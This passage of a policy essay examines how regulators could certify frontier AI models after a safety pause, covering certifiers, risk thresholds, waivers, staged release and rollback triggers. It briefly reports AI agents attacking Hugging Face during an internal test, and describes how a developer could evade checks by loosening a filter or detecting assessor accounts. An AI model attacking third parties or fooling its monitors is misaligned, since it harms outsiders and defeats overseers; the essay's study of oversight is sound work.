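Whichever account is right, the secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether a model was approved because it passed a test or because its developer negotiated well. Officials may have good reasons to keep particular attacks secret, since publishing them would help criminals. But they could publish the criterion, the name of the official who signs and the reasons for each decision without revealing the attacks.

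### An international body

An international certifier would depend less on any one company or country, but it would have the weakest powers, at least at first. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the nearest existing model, sends inspectors to check what countries declare about their nuclear material. It can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, but it can't close a plant, and its access depends largely on agreements with each country.

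Access would probably be harder to arrange for AI, because a government that regards a model as a military asset won't want foreign inspectors near its weights. Conner leaves open whether the American framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments at all. If it does, even close allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable 5, might lose the chance to check an American claim.

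Several national regulators could instead decide separately, as they did before the 737 MAX returned to service. This worked for aircraft because a country that doubted the FAA could keep the MAX out of its airspace. It would work less well for AI, because if France refused to allow the water-utility model but the United States approved it, someone in the United States could still use it to attack a French utility. The most lenient country with a frontier developer would then decide how much risk everyone else faced. A shared certifier would solve that problem only if countries agreed to obey its refusals, so it makes more sense as part of a treaty than as a way to end one company's pause.

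### Governments that want the models they judge

Government certifiers have conflicts of interest too. The US government uses frontier models for cyber defence and wants American companies to stay ahead of China. An official who refuses to certify a model may be keeping it from another part of the same government. The June order shows how this can affect a decision, since the first users to regain access to Mythos 5 were US organisations defending their own systems. Officials may have been right to put defenders first, but they were also favouring users they wanted to have the model.

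Something similar is happening with the new presidential aircraft, a repeatedly delayed Boeing project. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the programme office is revising its test plan so that the Air Force can take over airworthiness certification from the FAA. The Air Force knows military equipment better than the FAA does, but it is also the customer waiting for a late delivery. It has some reason to be careful, because it would suffer badly from a mistake that endangered the president. If a government approved the water-utility model too early, much of the harm would fall on utilities and their customers instead.

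A government could also refuse to certify a safe model to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim reads Anthropic's draft bill as coming from a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted and that now wants protection. If one administration had full control of the exit test, it could be too lax with its allies and too strict with its critics. Naming the responsible official and publishing the reasons for each decision would make both kinds of abuse easier to see, but wouldn't rule them out.

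Requiring signatures from both the regulator and an evaluator that the regulator doesn't control would protect better against early approval. If each certifier has an independent 10% chance of passing a bad filter, the chance that both pass it is 1%. The requirement would also cause delays. If each certifier has an independent 10% chance of rejecting a good filter, about 19% of good filters will fail to get both signatures.

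The calculation is valid only if the two certifiers' errors are independent. If both rely on the same developer logs and a failed test is missing from them, both can wrongly certify in good faith that the criteria are met. At least one certifier therefore has to run some tests of its own.

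## Deciding to resume, in steps that can be reversed

Even if both certifiers are right, they have established only that the safeguards met the criteria. For the water-utility filter, that would mean fewer than 1% of professional hackers could get through in 100 hours. Somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking, given what people lose while the model stays off the market. Amodei concedes that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, so waiting for zero risk would make the pause permanent.

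### When the remaining risk is small enough

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if it is safe and a harm H if it is not, and that waiting brings nothing. If the probability of harm is *p*, the average result of a release is:

(1 − p) × B − p × H

This is better than waiting when:

p < B / (B + H)

If the harm H would be 999 times the benefit B, the limit B / (B + H) is 1 in 1,000. A release worth $10 million would make sense only if the chance of a $9.99 billion disaster were below 0.1%. Doubling H roughly halves the limit, so the severity of a disaster matters as much as its likelihood.

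Waiting can do damage, which the formula leaves out. For example, utilities that could have used the model to find their weak points stay exposed. If waiting does damage C, the limit rises to (B + C) / (B + H), which is double the original limit, or 1 in 500, when C equals B.

Waiting can also provide information. Suppose the chance that the filter is unsafe is 1 in 2,000, half the original limit. Releasing at once would gain 0.5B on average. Another month of tests that caught 95% of unsafe filters and never rejected a safe one would raise the average to about 0.97B. The developer should wait unless the delay would lose nearly half of B, even though the simple rule already allows the release.

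H also depends on whether anyone can stop the harm once it starts. If cutting off access early would prevent 90% of the damage, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 1%. This is the main argument for a reversible release.

Finally, the formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. The developer and its customers would get most of the benefit from the water-utility model, while people who had never used it could lose their water supply. A developer that kept the whole benefit but paid for only a tenth of the damage would also arrive at a limit of about 1%, ten times the limit that makes sense for everyone together. This is a good reason either to have someone other than the developer make the decision or to make the developer liable for the full damage.

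Nobody can measure *p* to within 1 in 1,000 for a new AI model. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) would still like regulators to cap risk directly, using estimates from outside assessors. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month, which adds up to about 11% a year. They think a cap would reward companies for choosing safer methods, but they admit that subjective estimates leave it open to abuse by a malicious or incompetent government.

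### If nobody decides

If the pause continues when a regulator misses its deadline, the developer has a strong reason to supply good evidence quickly, and nobody can mistake silence for approval. But officials could block a safe model for years without giving a reason that anyone could challenge. If the pause lapses instead, officials have to act, but a developer can use up the review time by delivering its evidence late or burying the important results in thousands of pages.

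Short deadlines make that easier. The US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review window, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Outside evaluation could take up nearly all of that window. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that no frontier company appears to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, or about four weeks, which is the minimum under the European Union's code of practice.

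In the US, a company may start testing a new drug on people if the Food and Drug Administration raises no objection within 30 days, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. An AI regulator could similarly allow a small trial with vetted users unless it objects by a deadline, but require its explicit approval for general release.

### Trading one criterion against another

The best argument for requiring every criterion to pass is that a strong result on one can't make up for failure on another. If the filter passes easily but a hired team copies the decoy file that stands in for the model's weights, the filter's score would not help against a real thief.

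*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes the repeated retraining of a small AI model, has a rule of this kind. A new version replaces the old one only if it passes four checks. For example, its accuracy may fall by at most five percentage points on the tests for earlier versions and by at most two on a fixed set of general tasks. An unmeasured check counts as a failure. A test for ending a pause needs that last rule too, because otherwise a developer could skip any check it expected to fail.

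A long list of compulsory tests will reject many good models by chance. A good model with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests will pass all ten only about 60% of the time. Some safeguards can also make up for others. A developer that blocks new attack methods within an hour can tolerate a slightly weaker filter than one that takes a week. A sensible compromise is to set a minimum for every criterion and allow trade-offs only above the minimums.

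### Waivers

Refusing a release sometimes does more harm than allowing it. If criminals are already attacking utilities through an unknown flaw, engineers may need the water-utility model that night, before its tests are complete. If officials couldn't waive a criterion, they would be tempted to reinterpret it, which is harder to detect than a waiver. But waivers became common in US weapons programmes, and a developer that expects one has less reason to fix its filter.

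The official who grants a waiver should not work for the agency that wants to use the model. The waiver could cover only named users and expire after 30 days. If officials published each waiver, outsiders could count how often they make exceptions. But criminals could exploit some technical details, such as the fact that a model's filter fails in Portuguese, so officials could withhold those details until the developer has fixed the fault.

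### A rival abroad that does not stop

StanislavKrym quotes a passage from an essay in which Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei thinks Anthropic's four-month delay in releasing Mythos "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of its lead. Constantin reports that by October Anthropic was saying a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

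If criminals can already get the same attack code from a rival's model, keeping the water-utility model off the market prevents less harm, so H falls. Utilities also then need good defensive tools sooner, so waiting does more harm. But the developer has an interest in exaggerating what the rival's model can do, and its own model may still be easier to use for attacks than the rival's.

After a rival's release, it would make sense for someone other than the developer to re-estimate B and H within two weeks, while the criteria stay in force. The criterion for securing the weights should not be relaxed in any case, because a theft could help the rival catch up.

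### Criteria that keep getting stricter

People who oppose any release could add another test each time the developer passed the last one. They could also keep raising their estimate of H, since they can always imagine a worse disaster.

Finke encourages companies to develop their necessary conditions for release into sufficient ones. A developer that fails a necessary condition must wait, and one that passes may still have to wait, but a developer that meets a sufficient condition may go ahead. A regulator could make its criteria sufficient by fixing them, along with B and H, when the pause begins and saving any stricter version for the next model.

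A frozen list of criteria can't account for hazards discovered during the pause. The FAA found a dangerous computer fault three months into the grounding of the 737 MAX, and a frozen list would have prevented the agency from requiring a repair. Officials therefore need to be able to add a criterion for a newly discovered hazard, provided they publish the evidence and specify what result would meet the new criterion.

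Regulators also have options between approval and refusal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they could ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training of the model. Those requests need deadlines too, or they could become another way to delay a release indefinitely.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can let in vetted users first, then a limited number of public users, then everyone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes earlier research that describes release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. As long as the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can monitor use, enforce its rules and revoke access. The sizes in the table are illustrative.

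| Stage | Users | Evidence it yields | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | 500 people at known organisations | Whether the model is useful, and how often the filter blocks legitimate work | Deliberate misuse |
| Limited public use | 50,000 customers | How the filter copes with ordinary criminals and real traffic, and how fast staff respond | Skilled attackers who wait for general release |
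| General use | Anyone | Rare failures and unexpected uses | Slow harms, and misuse that leaves no trace in the logs |

If one person in 10,000 would try to misuse the model, a random group of 500 would have only about a 5% chance of including such a person, and vetting should reduce that chance further. In a random group of 50,000, the chance would be more than 99%. A first stage without misuse is therefore almost no evidence that the filter can stop criminals.

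The first stage can make later ones safer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners under its Project Glasswing programme. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare.

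Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom were among the partners, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic gave the partners $100 million of free use of its model to scan and repair their own systems and important open-source software. Each repair reduced the harm a later release could do. But this approach favours large companies, and a small-town water utility would probably have to wait longer for help.

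The restricted stage did not prevent the June order against Fable 5. A stage tests a safeguard only if its users have that safeguard switched on, and the partners were using Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Their work therefore probably gave Anthropic little evidence about Fable 5's filter.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a much shorter first stage. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave the models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The preview was partly meant to test whether the safeguards limited misuse while letting legitimate users finish normal work. OpenAI objected to making such government access the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending their systems.

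Quartz (2026) reports that general release followed 13 days later, after the Trump administration approved it. OpenAI had promised wider access "in the coming weeks" in its announcement but set no criteria for ending the preview, so outsiders could not tell what results from the partners would justify general release. The stages also restricted only customers' access. No limit on customers could have prevented an attack that same month, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

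Staged release also appears in company safety policies, though with little proof that it is enough. Stelling and colleagues quote one policy that includes "staged release to prepare the external ecosystem" among its safeguards, and they give the policy a score of 25% for showing that its deployment measures would keep risk within the company's limits.

### What staging cannot undo

An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests publishing research papers first, then offering hosted access, and releasing weights last. That order is sensible, but a developer cannot recall weights once they are released, so the last step needs its own decision, using the full value of H. The research summarized in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* includes a recommendation against unrestricted release of the most capable models.

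Publishing weights lets researchers inspect the model and keeps users from depending on one company. These benefits belong in B, and for a weak model they may easily outweigh the risk.

Hosted access also has permanent effects. A criminal who has saved working attack code keeps it after losing access. Competitors can also train their own models on the hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation. Lifland and colleagues expect Chinese companies to do this with American models.

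### Triggers for a new pause

A developer that has sold a model to thousands of customers will be reluctant to withdraw it, so it helps to agree beforehand on what would justify a withdrawal. Software engineers already do this with "canary" releases, in which a few users get a new version first. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends pairing them with automatic triggers for restoring the old version, such as alerts about leaked data or abnormal tool use. These triggers work for faults that show up quickly in the logs, but they might miss slower harms, such as an attacker using stolen code months later.

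For the water-utility model, any of these events could trigger a return to the previous stage:

- An independent team reproduces a method that gets working attack code on most attempts.
- Investigators trace a real attack to the model.
- The version that customers use no longer matches the version that assessors tested.
- The certificate expires, or monitoring fails for more than a day.

Requiring independent reproduction would prevent a competitor from taking the model off the market with an unverified report. But reproduction takes time, so the developer might have to restrict the affected function in the meantime.

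The response should also match the danger. Rasser wants a new US agency with remedies between doing nothing and shutting a model down, and Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks could help the agency choose among them. A narrow jailbreak that provides nothing beyond existing tools might need only a patch, while a universal jailbreak would justify restricting access to vetted users again. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, but it does not promise to withdraw the model.

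Customers will resist a withdrawal less if they have another model to use. When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A developer could redirect all requests this way during a renewed pause, but it would have to keep the older model ready to run. The rollback command in *The Frontier Must Grow* does not work if there is no earlier version to return to.

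### One model from pause to release

Suppose the developer of the water-utility model halts the model's release on 4 January. The regulator adopts the three draft criteria, which cover the filter, the security of the weights and unintended behaviour, and fixes them for this model. The model must meet all three, and a missing result counts as a failure. The pause continues until the regulator decides. The regulator puts B at $100 million for a year of general use and H at $9.9 billion, which gives a limit of 1%.

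In February, two of 300 testers get working attack code. The developer repairs the filter, which creates a new version, so the old results no longer count. In April, none of 300 new testers succeeds. The weights and the model's behaviour also pass their checks, and the certifiers sign in May, with February's failure on the record.

The regulator's experts put the chance of a disaster from general release at between 0.5% and 3%. Since most of that range is above the limit, the regulator refuses general release but allows a first stage for 500 vetted users at utilities and security firms. Over the summer, these users find and fix many of the flaws that attackers could have used. The experts lower their estimate to between 0.2% and 0.8%, and in September the regulator admits 50,000 members of the public.

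Customers soon complain. The filter is blocking 0.6% of harmless requests, six times the agreed maximum, because maintenance staff ask about pumps and valves in ways that the test sample did not include. Reporting this honestly would require a new filter and six more weeks of testing. A product manager instead makes the filter less sensitive by changing a setting stored outside its files. Complaints fall, and the filter's digital fingerprint still matches the certified version.

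The fingerprint rule has failed, but as a second check, assessors use ordinary customer accounts each week to resend 100 attacks that the certified filter had blocked. This time 10 get through. The mismatch triggers a return to vetted-only access within a day.

The size of that sample matters a great deal. *The Frontier Must Grow* also compares the model in service with the tested one, but on at most eight tasks, and requires them to agree on only 75% of those. That may be enough to detect that somebody has installed the wrong small model. But if the loosened filter let through 10% of the old attacks, this check would catch the change only about 4% of the time. Even the larger sample would miss the change if the developer recognized the assessors' accounts and applied the strict setting only to them, much as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

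The developer builds a filter that handles maintenance questions properly, and it passes a full retest in November. Limited public use resumes in December. The regulator approves general release the following February, 13 months after the pause began, with the weights still unpublished and a new assessment due by May. Anyone who obtained working attack code during the nine days the weaker setting was live still has it.
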